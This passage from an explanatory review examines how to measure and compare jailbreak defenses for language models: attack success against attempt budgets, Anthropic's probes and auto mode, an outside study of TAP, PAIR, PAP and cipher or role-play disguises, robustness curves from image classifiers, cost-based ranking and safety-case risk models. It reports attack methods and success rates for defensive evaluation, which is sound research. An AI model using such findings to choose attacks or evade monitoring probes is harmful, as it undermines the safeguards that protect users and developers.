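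For agents that use a web browser, Anthropic tested *auto mode*, which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The test allowed ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 10 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Even with no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on these attacks' success rate across similar scenarios is nearly 3%. The attacks were also developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well auto mode would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

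### An outside study and its denominators

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with automated jailbreaks in June 2026, and later added Fable 5.1. The 7,826 harmful requests cover ten categories, from cybercrime to bad medical advice. Three other models judged every apparent success, and a success counted if at least two of them agreed. These are the original results:

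| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 901 of 7,826 (11.5%) | 477 of 7,826 (6.1%) |
| PAIR | 347 of 4,346 (8.0%) | 162 of 3,766 (4.3%) |
| PAP | 287 of 7,826 (3.7%) | 42 of 7,826 (0.5%) |
| Six fixed disguises | 85 of 46,956 (0.2%) | 21 of 46,956 (0.04%) |

The amount of work in an "attempt" varies between rows. One PAIR attempt could use up to 96 queries (12 rounds in each of 8 parallel searches). The fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, count as six separate attempts per request. Per request, they succeeded against Opus 4.8 up to 1.1% of the time, which is six times the rate in the table but far below TAP's rate. Pooling all the attacks would give Opus 4.8 a success rate of 2.4%, mostly because 70% of the attempts used the weakest method.

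The measured success rates also depended on the judges. One of the original three had approved 99% to 100% of the replies it judged, so a reply needed only one more vote to count as a success. Franco later required four of five judges to agree, which lowered TAP's success rate from 11.5% to 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and from 6.1% to 5.0% on Fable 5.

Under the stricter rule, TAP succeeded on 8.75% of requests against Fable 5.1, and PAP on 7.63%. Franco describes PAP as the cheapest and most effective attack on this model, but by these figures TAP is slightly more effective, so PAP doesn't dominate TAP and both belong on the tested frontier. Switching from PAP's single prompt to TAP's repeated search raises an attacker's success rate by only about one percentage point.

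Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 comes partly from replying less often. In the TAP and PAP tests, it gave a non-empty reply to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among non-empty replies, TAP's success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Empty replies are still a real obstacle to attackers, who gain nothing from them. Whether this is a good trade for the developer depends on how many harmless requests Fable 5 also leaves unanswered.

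Fable 5.1 had a combined TAP and PAP rate of 8.2%, worse than both Fable 5 (2.7%) and Opus 4.8 (5.8%). Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the gap. About 1% of attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded, which fits with how little success Anthropic's outside testers had, but nearly 46% succeeded on requests about psychological manipulation. None of these tests included the monitoring and other protections around a finished product, so attacks on one would probably succeed less often.

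### Money, skill, detection and the full system

None of these results gives the cost of an attack in money. AISI counts hours, while Anthropic and Franco count attempts. Developers who pay bounties for jailbreaks could publish the amounts and how long the bounties went unclaimed, which would give a rough idea of what a jailbreak costs.

The published figures also make it hard to judge attacker skill. AISI's experts and an attacker trained on the test scenarios are both near the top of the skill range. Anthropic calls Shade's conditions highly permissive because a real attacker usually can't practice on the exact target. A test that gave novices a fixed number of hours and only public tools would better measure what the most common attackers can do.

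Anthropic gives the risk of detection as another reason why real attackers can't try 200 times, but it doesn't report that risk alongside the success rates, which it could greatly reduce. With probes on, the newer Shade's success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% to 12.80%, so the probes probably stopped at least 44 attempts in every 100. In the test, Shade could keep trying after a stopped attempt, and it broke 36 of 40 scenarios. If the first stopped attempt had ended the attack, perhaps because the provider blocked the sender, Shade would have succeeded at most about 23% of the time, assuming all scenarios were equally difficult.

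The largest gap is the lack of a curve showing how often adaptive attacks succeed against a complete product as attempts increase. In its September results, Anthropic ran Shade against the probes but not the rest of auto mode, and tested auto mode only with attacks written for an older model. The Shade tables also omit results between one and 200 attempts, a range that probably includes many real attackers. If attempts at a scenario are independent, the newer Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 with probes on could be anywhere from 13% to 75% after ten attempts, depending on how much the scenarios differ in difficulty. Anthropic could narrow that range without new tests by publishing the number of successes in each scenario.

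## How can defenses be ranked when their curves cross?

In the earlier example, each attempt against defense A has a 2% chance of success, while defense B leaves a tenth of the goals unprotected. A does better against attackers who make up to five attempts per goal, and B does better against those who make more. A developer who can deploy only one still has to choose between them, and anyone who publishes a ranking has to put one first. Researchers who study image classifiers faced this problem years ago, and most of the proposed solutions come from their work.

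### Robustness curves for images

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting a classifier's errors against the size of the change an attacker may make to a picture:

R(ε) = share of pictures that some change of size ε or less causes the classifier to mislabel

At ε = 0 this is the ordinary error rate, and it cannot fall as ε grows. One common measure of size is the largest change to any single brightness value. A size of 8/255 means no value changes by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

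A year later, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed how much a ranking can depend on ε. They compared an ordinary classifier with four that had been trained to resist attacks, using a standard set of small pictures called CIFAR-10. "Margin" training pushes the classifier's decision boundary away from the training pictures. The table gives error rates under attack:

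| Largest change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin and adversarial | Margin, several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defenses at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. At 8/255, it trails the third-place defense by only one point and the best by 19.

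Testing at several thresholds doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite sets of thresholds with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers where one has the lower error rate at every threshold in the first set and the other at every threshold in the second. The proof places data points at chosen distances from each classifier's decision boundary so that the two error curves cross repeatedly.

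Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, found that the curves for two well-known forms of adversarial training cross. Against attackers with full access, TRADES was more accurate than PGD-AT at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. They also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries, much like the ASR@k curves now used for language models. They point out that a defense that fails completely after 100 steps is more resistant than one that does so after 10, although both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

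The attacker's access can also change the ranking. With changes of up to 8/255, RSE, a defense that adds random noise inside the classifier, kept 79.7% accuracy against an attack that could only send queries, while PGD-AT kept 65.5%. Against a full-access attack, RSE kept 23.5% and PGD-AT kept 48.3%.

A full curve used to take a lot of computation. An exact one requires finding the smallest successful change to every picture, so researchers approximate the curve with attacks. An attack that searches for the smallest change gives the whole curve in one run per picture, because the tester can then count how many changes are smaller than each ε. An attack designed for a fixed ε has to be run again for each value of ε. The computation required may be one reason few researchers published curves. Of 22 papers from three major conferences that Risse and colleagues checked, 12 gave results for a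 single threshold and only 5 examined the full range.

### The case for one threshold

A single threshold makes results easier to check and compare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

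Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, turned this into a public leaderboard with one threshold for each image dataset and type of change. The organizers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on the designers' figures, and they list a lower accuracy if anyone finds a stronger attack. A warning appears when an attack without access to the classifier's internals does noticeably better than the attacks with access, which suggests that the attacks with access have failed. AutoAttack reduced one classifier's accuracy under attack from a published 52.4% to 18.5% and triggered the warning. More restarts of one of AutoAttack's attacks reduced it to 7.4%.

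These corrections are much larger than the differences at the top of the leaderboard, where the first three entries in the 2020 paper were within about two percentage points of each other. A single point on a curve measured with strong attacks is therefore more useful than a whole curve measured with weak ones. However, RobustBench's standard test excludes classifiers that use randomness, have no useful gradient or run an optimization for each picture, because no standard attack tests them reliably.

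The choice of threshold affects the ranking even when the attacks are strong. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving away from RobustBench's thresholds changes the position of nearly every defense. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, all ten ranked classifiers moved by at least two places.

Computing a curve also no longer takes more computation than running a single strong test. Scionis and colleagues combine attacks that search for the smallest successful change and keep the best result for each picture. They measure computation by counting forward and backward passes through the classifier. With 4,000 passes, and the size of a change measured as straight-line distance, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defenses. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes to test one threshold. For image classifiers, computation is no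 longer a good reason to publish only one point.

### Dominance and fixed budgets

When curves cross, the safest approach is to rank two defenses only if one is at least as good as the other everywhere. The table from Risse and colleagues compares four defenses, which form six pairs. This rule ranks two pairs, because the robust loss and the combination of margin and adversarial training both beat margin training for several norms at all three sizes. Leaving the other four pairs unranked is accurate, but it doesn't help a developer choose between the two strongest defenses.

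Another solution is to take the budget from the threat model. If a provider can reliably stop each attacker after five attempts per goal, only the first five attempts matter and A is the better defense. For pictures, the data can suggest a limit on the size of the change. In CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues found two pictures from different classes that differ by no more than 0.27 of the brightness range at any point, so a change of that size can turn one into the other. The smallest such difference was 0.88 for handwritten digits and 0.07 for traffic signs, so a limit of 0.3 is reasonable for the digits but not for the signs.

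Developers can also tune their defenses to a published budget. On two image datasets, Risse and colleagues found that the curve of a trained classifier changed slope near the threshold used in training, which could be a sign of overfitting to that threshold. Similarly, a language-model defense that blocked the first ten attempts and failed on the eleventh would get a perfect score in a ten-attempt test. Publishing the curve on both sides of the chosen budget would reveal such a failure.

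### How known costs select a point

Research on detectors offers a more precise method when the costs of different mistakes are known. A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false-alarm rate as its threshold varies. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, explain how to choose between detectors whose ROC curves cross. Let h be the share of cases that are harmful, M the cost of missing one, and F the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per case is:

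h × (1 − detection rate) × M + (1 − h) × false-alarm rate × F

Two points on the graph have the same average cost if the line between them has this slope:

slope = (1 − h) × F ÷ (h × M)

The best point is where a line with this slope touches the outer edge of all the curves. Suppose harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by five to one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the slope is 5, which favors a detector with few false alarms. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 0.2, and a detector that catches more harmful cases may be better despite its extra false alarms.

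The same method can set a misuse monitor's threshold. The cross-account monitor built by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues caught 65.8% of attack campaigns when it wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations, and 85% when it wrongly refused 4.3%. If there are 10,000 harmless conversations for every campaign, the stricter setting wrongly refuses 283 more conversations per campaign and catches 0.192 more campaigns on average. It is worth using only if a missed campaign does at least about 1,470 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A provider may well know whether the actual ratio is nearer 100 or 100,000, even if it doesn't know the exact figure.

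Detectors' curves often cross too. Provost and Fawcett cite a study of six medical data sets in which no method was best at every false-alarm rate. In their own study of ten other data sets, a single method was best at every false-alarm rate on only one data set.

### Areas depend on the axis

When costs are unknown, researchers often summarize each curve by the area under it. *AttackBench* (2024) ranks attacks on image classifiers this way. For defenses, Scionis and colleagues propose a Defense Optimality Index based on the gap between a defense's curve and the best robustness that any tested defense achieves at each perturbation size. The index covers the whole range of sizes, so researchers don't have to choose a single ε.

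Two detectors can have the same area under the ROC curve and still suit different users. In an example from Provost and Fawcett, 50 of 100 cases are harmful. One detector puts 20 harmful cases at the top of its list and orders the rest at random. The other puts 20 harmless cases at the bottom and orders the rest at random. Both have an area of 0.7. Staff with time to review only 20 cases would find 20 harmful ones with the first detector and 12.5 on average with the second. With time for 80 cases, they would find 42.5 on average with the first and all 50 with the second.

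An area also depends on the range and scale of the horizontal axis. Divided by the width of the range, it becomes an average height. For defenses A and B, this is the attacker's average success over the range of attempts:

| Range of attempts | A, linear axis | A, logarithmic axis | B, either axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5.8% | 4.9% | 10% |
| 1 to 10 | 10.4% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 1 to 100 | 57.5% | 28.4% | 10% |

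Measured by area, B is slightly better over 1 to 10 attempts on a linear axis, but A is clearly better on a logarithmic one. On both axes, A is better over 1 to 5 attempts and B is better over 1 to 100. Comparing areas therefore means choosing a range and a scale instead of a single budget, and those choices are easier to overlook. The average efficiency in *Risk Under Pressure* also summarizes a curve by an area, so it depends on the same choices.

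Each axis implies an assumption about when attackers stop. A linear axis from 1 to 10 corresponds to an attacker who is equally likely to stop after any number of attempts in that range. A logarithmic axis gives the range from 1 to 2 as much weight as the range from 5 to 10, which implies that many more attackers give up early.

Stating such an assumption directly is clearer. Suppose each attacker has one goal, and some make a single attempt while the rest, the persistent attackers, make 100. Under A, 2% of single-attempt attackers and 86.7% of persistent ones succeed, compared with 10% of both groups under B. A therefore lets fewer attackers succeed only if less than 9.4% of them are persistent. A provider could estimate that share from its records of banned accounts, although the most skilled attackers may not appear in them. If persistent attackers also do more damage per success, the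 break-even share is lower.

### A penalty for extra steps

The step penalty in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, mentioned earlier, combines success and effort without using an area. The score for each goal is:

score = max(0, S − c × (K ÷ N)²)

S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, K is the number of steps after the first, N is the most such steps allowed, and c is the largest possible penalty. The step-discounted ASR is the average score over all goals. The experiments use c = 0.2 and about 100 harmful requests, with up to 250 steps for GCG, 20 for PAIR and one for PAP:

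| Target | GCG: ASR, discounted | PAIR: ASR, discounted | PAP: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54%, 45.3% | 17%, 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46%, 39.0% | 31%, 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 53%, 45.1% | 60%, 48.0% | 60.8% |

Every discounted score for PAIR is 0.8 times its ASR because, according to the paper, PAIR always ran for its full 20 steps and each success received the maximum penalty. The discounted scores therefore add no information about when PAIR succeeded or which model resisted it longer. The GCG scores do contain information about timing, because the penalty depends on the step that produced the best string. They imply that successful strings usually came late in the search.

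The size of the penalty can decide the ranking. On Mistral-7B, PAIR is six points ahead of PAP by ASR but 0.2 points behind after the discount. If c were 0.19 instead of 0.2, PAIR would still be ahead. The paper gives no reason for choosing c = 0.2, and a gap of 0.2 points is far too small to mean anything with 100 requests.

The penalty also depends on each attack's limit. An attack that succeeds after 20 extra steps loses 0.2 if its limit is 20 but about 0.001 if its limit is 250, even though the defender had the same number of chances to notice it. A tester could avoid this by using one limit for all attacks.

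The paper penalizes extra calls because they risk detection, so a penalty based on that risk would be easier to justify. If a monitor flags each call independently with probability f, an attack that needs n calls finishes unflagged with probability (1 − f)^n. At f = 1%, this is 82% for 20 calls and 8% for 250. The value of f would still be uncertain, but a provider could measure it. The paper recommends publishing the ordinary ASR next to the discounted one, which at least lets readers apply their own penalty.

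### Usefulness as another axis

None of these comparisons accounts for how much a defense worsens the model for ordinary users. A model that refused every request would have a perfect curve but be useless. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy in 186 defended image classifiers listed by RobustBench. CIFAR-10 classifiers defended against changes of up to 8/255 were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best undefended classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended classifiers with the same or a similar design. Across the whole study, about half of the design matches were approximate.

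Bunzel reports the loss of ordinary accuracy and the accuracy under attack separately. A developer who knows how common attacks are can combine them to calculate whether a defense is worthwhile. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the study correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best undefended classifier correctly classifies 99.5% of ordinary pictures and probably almost no attacked ones, like the ordinary classifier that Risse and colleagues tested. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the defended classifier makes fewer of them only when more than about 7% of pictures are attacked. If one picture in 1,000 is attacked, a mistake on an attacked picture has to do about 78 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake to justify the defense.

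More robust classifiers can also be more accurate on ordinary pictures. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers average 93.7% on such pictures, compared with 87.5% for all 98 in that group. Many of the weaker defenses are therefore probably less accurate both under attack and on ordinary pictures.

For language models, Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared combinations of 15 defenses on four measures: the average percentage by which they cut attack success, the change in answer quality on ordinary requests, the size of the extra models, and the added delay. They measured quality by how often a judge model preferred the answers to those of a reference model. They found no single best defense and recommended three combinations for different priorities:

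| Priority | Cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Extra parameters | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 seconds |
| Usefulness | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
| Small size | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | none |

None of the three dominates another. Each additional measure makes dominance rarer, because a defense needs to be better on only one measure to avoid being dominated. For example, one set of input filters cuts attack success by 90.2% and reduces quality by 12.1%. Replacing one of its filters, a perplexity check, with a larger guard model improves these figures to 94.2% and 9.9%. The new set would dominate the original if only security and quality counted, but the original needs about half as much memory.

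The priorities also transferred poorly to newer models. On GPT-5.4-mini, the "security" combination cut attack success by 100% and improved answer quality by 1.4%, while the "usefulness" combination cut attack success by 92.3% and reduced answer quality by 1.9%. The "security" combination also did better on answer quality with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Different measures of usefulness can also disagree. Luo and Han also counted how many of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts each combination blocked. On GPT-5.4-mini, the small combination blocked 1.2%, compared with 7.6% and 8.0% for the other two, but it reduced ordinary answer quality the most. The block rate might matter more for a service used by nurses or security engineers, and answer quality might matter more for a general writing assistant.

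The security figures are probably too favorable, because Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models and didn't adapt them to the defenses. To choose between combinations, they suggest setting limits first and then optimizing what matters most. For instance, a developer who can accept at most half a second of delay would rule out the "security" combination and choose the "usefulness" one, which reduces attack success more than the other remaining combination. This avoids deciding how many seconds of delay a percentage point of security is worth, but a small change in the limit can change the choice.

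## Is a defense that only raises the attacker's cost worth having?

Comparing curves assumes that a defense can be worth having even if attackers eventually get past it. Some researchers reject this and ask only whether a determined attacker can break the defense. Others reply that most security works by making attacks cost more than they are worth.

### Two standards

Nasr and colleagues take the first position. They write that they aim to study only whether a defense is effective, not how hard it is to break. They accept a defense that rests on computational difficulty if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can supply, as with encryption. But a defense that a cluster of graphics cards can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard. At an assumed $4 an hour per card, a day on a cluster of 100 costs $9,600.

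*Risk Under Pressure* takes the opposite position, based on an older idea called the *work factor*, the effort needed to breach a system. It argues that real attackers have limited budgets and choose attacks by their return on investment, so developers should aim to make the cheapest attack expensive enough to deter realistic attackers and don't need perfect robustness.

The disagreement arises partly because people evaluate defenses for different purposes. Nasr and colleagues tested defenses that researchers had presented as effective, and one good attack is enough to refute a general claim. The search attack succeeded 71% of the time against the PIGuard filter, which refutes any claim that PIGuard stops prompt injection. But a company deciding whether to install the filter may still find it worth the price if most attackers give up early.

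### Encryption only raises the cost too

Anyone who can try every key can break a cipher with a fixed key length, so such ciphers only raise the attacker's cost. Course slides from Georgia Tech estimate the search time for DES, a US encryption standard from 1976 with 56-bit keys. One machine trying 25 million keys per second would take about 23 years on average to find the key, and a thousand such machines would take about eight days.

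Cryptographers can rely solely on increasing the attacker's work because they can increase it enormously with little extra work for the defender. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost no work for the defender. A 128-bit key has 2⁷² (about 5 × 10²¹) times as many possible values as a 56-bit one. In the experiments on adversarial training, by contrast, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the attacker's.

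They also report it as a frontier. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, define security through a game. The attacker submits pairs of messages, and the system encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right message of every pair. The attacker has to work out which. An attacker's *advantage* is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for always being right. The security of the scheme is then a function:

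Adv(t, q, μ) = the largest advantage of any attacker with running time t, q queries and μ bits of encrypted text

Bellare and colleagues count queries separately from running time because attackers usually find it harder to get encrypted messages from the target than to compute on their own machines. The attacker frontier separates target calls from other costs for much the same reason.

One of the schemes they analyze is cipher block chaining, which cuts a message into blocks of l bits and mixes each encrypted block into the next. After n blocks, the attacker's advantage is at most:

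2ε + (n² − n) ÷ 2^l

Here ε is the best possible advantage against the underlying block cipher, which cryptographers assume to be tiny. The second term applies even if the cipher is perfect. These are its values for two block sizes:

| Blocks encrypted with one key | 64-bit blocks (as in DES) | 128-bit blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (2²⁰) | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 268 million (2²⁸) | 0.4% | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |
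| 2.1 billion (2³¹) | 25% | 1 in 7 × 10¹⁹ |

With 64-bit blocks, 2.1 billion blocks is only about 17 gigabytes. A user can stay on the safe part of the curve by changing keys well before reaching that amount, or by switching to larger blocks. Calling both columns "breakable" would be accurate but wouldn't help the user decide when to change keys or whether to use larger blocks.

Cryptographers have both a bound on the frontier and known attacks, while testers of language models have only attacks. If the assumption about the cipher is right, the bound holds for every attacker with the stated resources, including those who use methods nobody has invented yet. Bellare and colleagues also give attacks that come within a constant factor of the bound, so the true frontier lies in a narrow band.

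### Certified products and effort to breach

Most security products have no such proofs. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying them, combines the two standards by passing or failing a product against a stated level of attacker. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. Together these ratings give the *attack potential*. A product passes if it withstands attackers up to the level its certificate names.

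The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) doesn't require evaluators to test vulnerabilities that only a stronger attacker could exploit. It does require them to search public vulnerability databases again if their last search is at least 30 days old when the final report is ready, because newly published attacks are easy to copy.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, wanted a measure of how systems behave under attack, because certificates of that era mainly recorded which safeguards a system had. They started from reliability engineering, which describes a machine by how long it runs before it fails. Time doesn't work for security, since a weak system can run for years if nobody attacks it. They replaced time with the attacker's effort, including money, hours, skill and any practice on other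 systems. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the *security function* is:

R(e) = P(E > e)

This is the probability that the system survives an attack of effort e, so 1 − R(e) is a curve of success against effort.

The simplest assumption is that each unit of effort has the same chance of producing a breach. R(e) then falls exponentially, and ten attackers who each spend 10 hours are exactly as dangerous as one who spends 100. Littlewood and colleagues call this assumption naive. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which makes later hours less productive, but learning from failures has the opposite effect.

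Littlewood and colleagues also asked whether R(e) ever reaches zero, or whether some systems would survive unlimited effort. They left such questions to experiments in which "tame" attackers try to break into a system while researchers record their effort. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reports a pilot experiment, and *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995) describes two experiments on measuring effort and reward. The UK AI Security Institute now takes the same kind of measurement when it records how many hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak.

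### One discovery, many uses

Littlewood and colleagues observed that, after the first breach, some vulnerabilities allow many more with little extra effort. If finding an attack costs F, each use costs v and attackers use it n times, then:

average cost per use = F ÷ n + v

An attack that costs $10,000 to find and works 1,000 times costs $10 a use, plus v. The institute measured a 40-fold rise in expert time between two systems, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is a rise from about $17 to $700. Over 1,000 uses, it is a rise from about 2 cents to 70 cents a use, and neither amount would deter many people.

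The number of uses depends on how quickly the developer fixes the weakness and how many people share the attack. Suppose each attacker uses a $10,000 attack ten times a day, and v is negligible:

| Time until the developer patches it | One attacker | 100 attackers sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1,000 a use | $10 a use |
| 10 days | $100 a use | $1 a use |
| 100 days | $10 a use | $0.10 a use |

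In this model, patching twice as fast raises the cost per use as much as doubling the cost of discovery. If each use earns $50, a lone attacker loses money when the patch comes after ten days (100 uses earn $5,000) and makes a large profit when it comes after 100 days. The cost of discovery is therefore hard to interpret without estimating how long the attack will keep working. Sharing the attack may shorten that time, because the developer has more chances to notice it.

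Developers can also compete with other buyers for jailbreaks. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer pays bounties for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets whenever the price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay. It retrains its models and filters on these jailbreaks every 24 hours.

Economic models of security show when reacting in this way is good enough. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) treats a computer network as a set of routes an attacker could take. The defender divides a fixed budget among the routes, and every unit spent on a route makes it more expensive to use. The paper judges the defense by the *return on attack*, which is the attacker's payoff divided by the attacker's cost.

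In one example, an attacker can break into a web server and from there reach a more valuable database. If the defender splits the budget equally between the two steps, the attacker's best return is 1. Spending everything on the web server raises that return to 5. Spending everything on the database lets the attacker take the web server at no cost, so the return is unlimited. A high average cost does not protect the system if one valuable route still costs little to attack. The same problem can arise within a language model. *Risk Under Pressure* found that the computation needed to break one model varied by up to about five times between types of harm.

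Barth and colleagues prove that a defender who starts out knowing none of the attack routes, and gradually moves money toward the ones attackers use, eventually does almost as well as the best fixed plan made with knowledge of every route. The proof holds even if attackers are irrational, but it assumes the defender can move money freely and survive a number of attacks.

### Where deterrence fails

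Raising the cost of an attack deters only attackers who care about cost. Littlewood and colleagues list revenge and curiosity, as well as money, among attackers' rewards. A state agency may regard $10,000 as trivial, and a hobbyist may enjoy the hours of work that a tester counts as a cost. A higher cost stops such attackers only if it exceeds what they can spend.

Barth and colleagues expect some deterred attackers to attack another organization instead, which is a success for the defender in their model. The public may benefit little if attackers can get the same help for less from another company's AI model.

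An attack's measured cost can also fall over time. If it halves every year, an attack that costs $1 million now will cost less than $1,000 in ten years. Attackers can also save computation by developing an attack on a small open model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can respond with new safeguards, but it can't withdraw copies of weights it has published. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that people with the weights can retrain the model and remove its safety layers.

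For some harms, a single successful attack is catastrophic. Suppose 1,000 people attack a system and each has a 0.1% chance of success. If each success is a $5,000 fraud, the expected loss is $5,000, which a business can absorb. If each success starts a deadly epidemic, the chance of at least one epidemic is 63%. A defense that makes success ten times less likely cuts that chance to about 10%, which is a large benefit, but few people would accept the remaining risk. A defense that raises the attacker's cost can be worth having and still not be enough to justify releasing the system.

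### From a curve to a risk estimate

Deciding what is enough requires an estimate of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates it for each way of misusing a model as:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

It then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) has a similar formula with three factors: a benchmark's failure rate, how common the misuse is, and how severe it is. An attack success rate can therefore supply at most the first factor. A curve of success rate against budget supplies it for a range of attackers.

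Clymer and colleagues work this out in the most detail, as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their hypothetical AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The developer wants to show that the assistant adds less expected harm per year than a fixed threshold. It proceeds as follows:

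1. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), and how long people persist before giving up.
2. They estimate the chance of success after a given time without the assistant.
3. They use tests of the model's abilities to estimate the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards.
4. Red-teamers attack the safeguards, which gives the time E(r) needed to get answers to r harmful requests. This includes time lost to account bans.
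5. The developer adds that time to each attempt and recalculates the chance of success.
6. It subtracts the risk without the assistant from the risk with the protected assistant.

In each scenario, the risk is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) × f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of how long people persist. (The published formula for the scenario without an assistant contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, evidently by mistake.) If a novice makes Q requests per week, the safeguards change the curve according to:

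p_protected(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r ÷ Q)

A novice still makes the same progress as before, but later. To see how this delay affects the risk, suppose 100 people make an attempt each year. 80 give up after 4 weeks, 15 after 20 weeks and 5 after 60 weeks. Anyone who finishes has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage.

| Scenario | Weeks to finish | People who finish | Expected damage per year |
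|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 50 | 5 | $50 million |
| Assistant, no safeguards | 10 | 20 | $200 million |
| Safeguards add 8 weeks | 18 | 20 | $200 million |
| Safeguards add 20 weeks | 30 | 5 | $50 million |

Adding 8 weeks nearly doubles the attacker's effort but doesn't reduce the extra risk, because everyone who would spend 10 weeks would also spend 18. Adding 20 weeks removes all the extra risk, even though the safeguards can still be broken, because the five people who persist could have finished without the assistant. This is the best argument for defenses that only raise the attacker's cost. Attackers usually have other ways to reach their goal, so a safeguard only needs to take longer to evade than the time the assistant saves. The example also shows why a cost is hard to interpret without knowing how much attackers are willing to spend.

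If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the added weeks disappear and the expected damage in the example returns to $200 million. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release and search the internet for other people's jailbreaks. They also simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because novices need time to make progress. A developer who can fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time.

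That margin depends on the kind of harm. If a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month is too long. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify where an attacker needs only a few requests. They also call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, though it could easily attract people who would otherwise not try.

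### The cost of acting on the answer

A jailbreak is only the first expense for many attackers. Someone with instructions for a weapon still has to buy materials and make it work, while someone with a defamatory article only has to post it. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, bring in this second cost:

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the plan, given the model's answer

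The probability falls as the *execution cost* rises. Execution cost covers expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles. A language model scored each request's severity and execution cost on short numerical scales, and people checked the cost scores.

Harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations had average execution costs of 1.35 and 1.13. The average across four standard test sets was 47% higher, so such tests overrepresent plans that few people could carry out.

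Models were also worst at refusing requests for plans that cost little to carry out. For one of OpenAI's open models, the attack success rate on requests with a severity of 3 was 34.4% at the lowest execution cost, 6.9% at the next level and about 1% or less at all higher levels. Chen and colleagues think models should refuse requests for cheap plans more reliably, because a cheap plan is more likely to lead to harm than an equally severe expensive one. Requests for cheap plans may more often have an innocent reading, which could explain part of the pattern.

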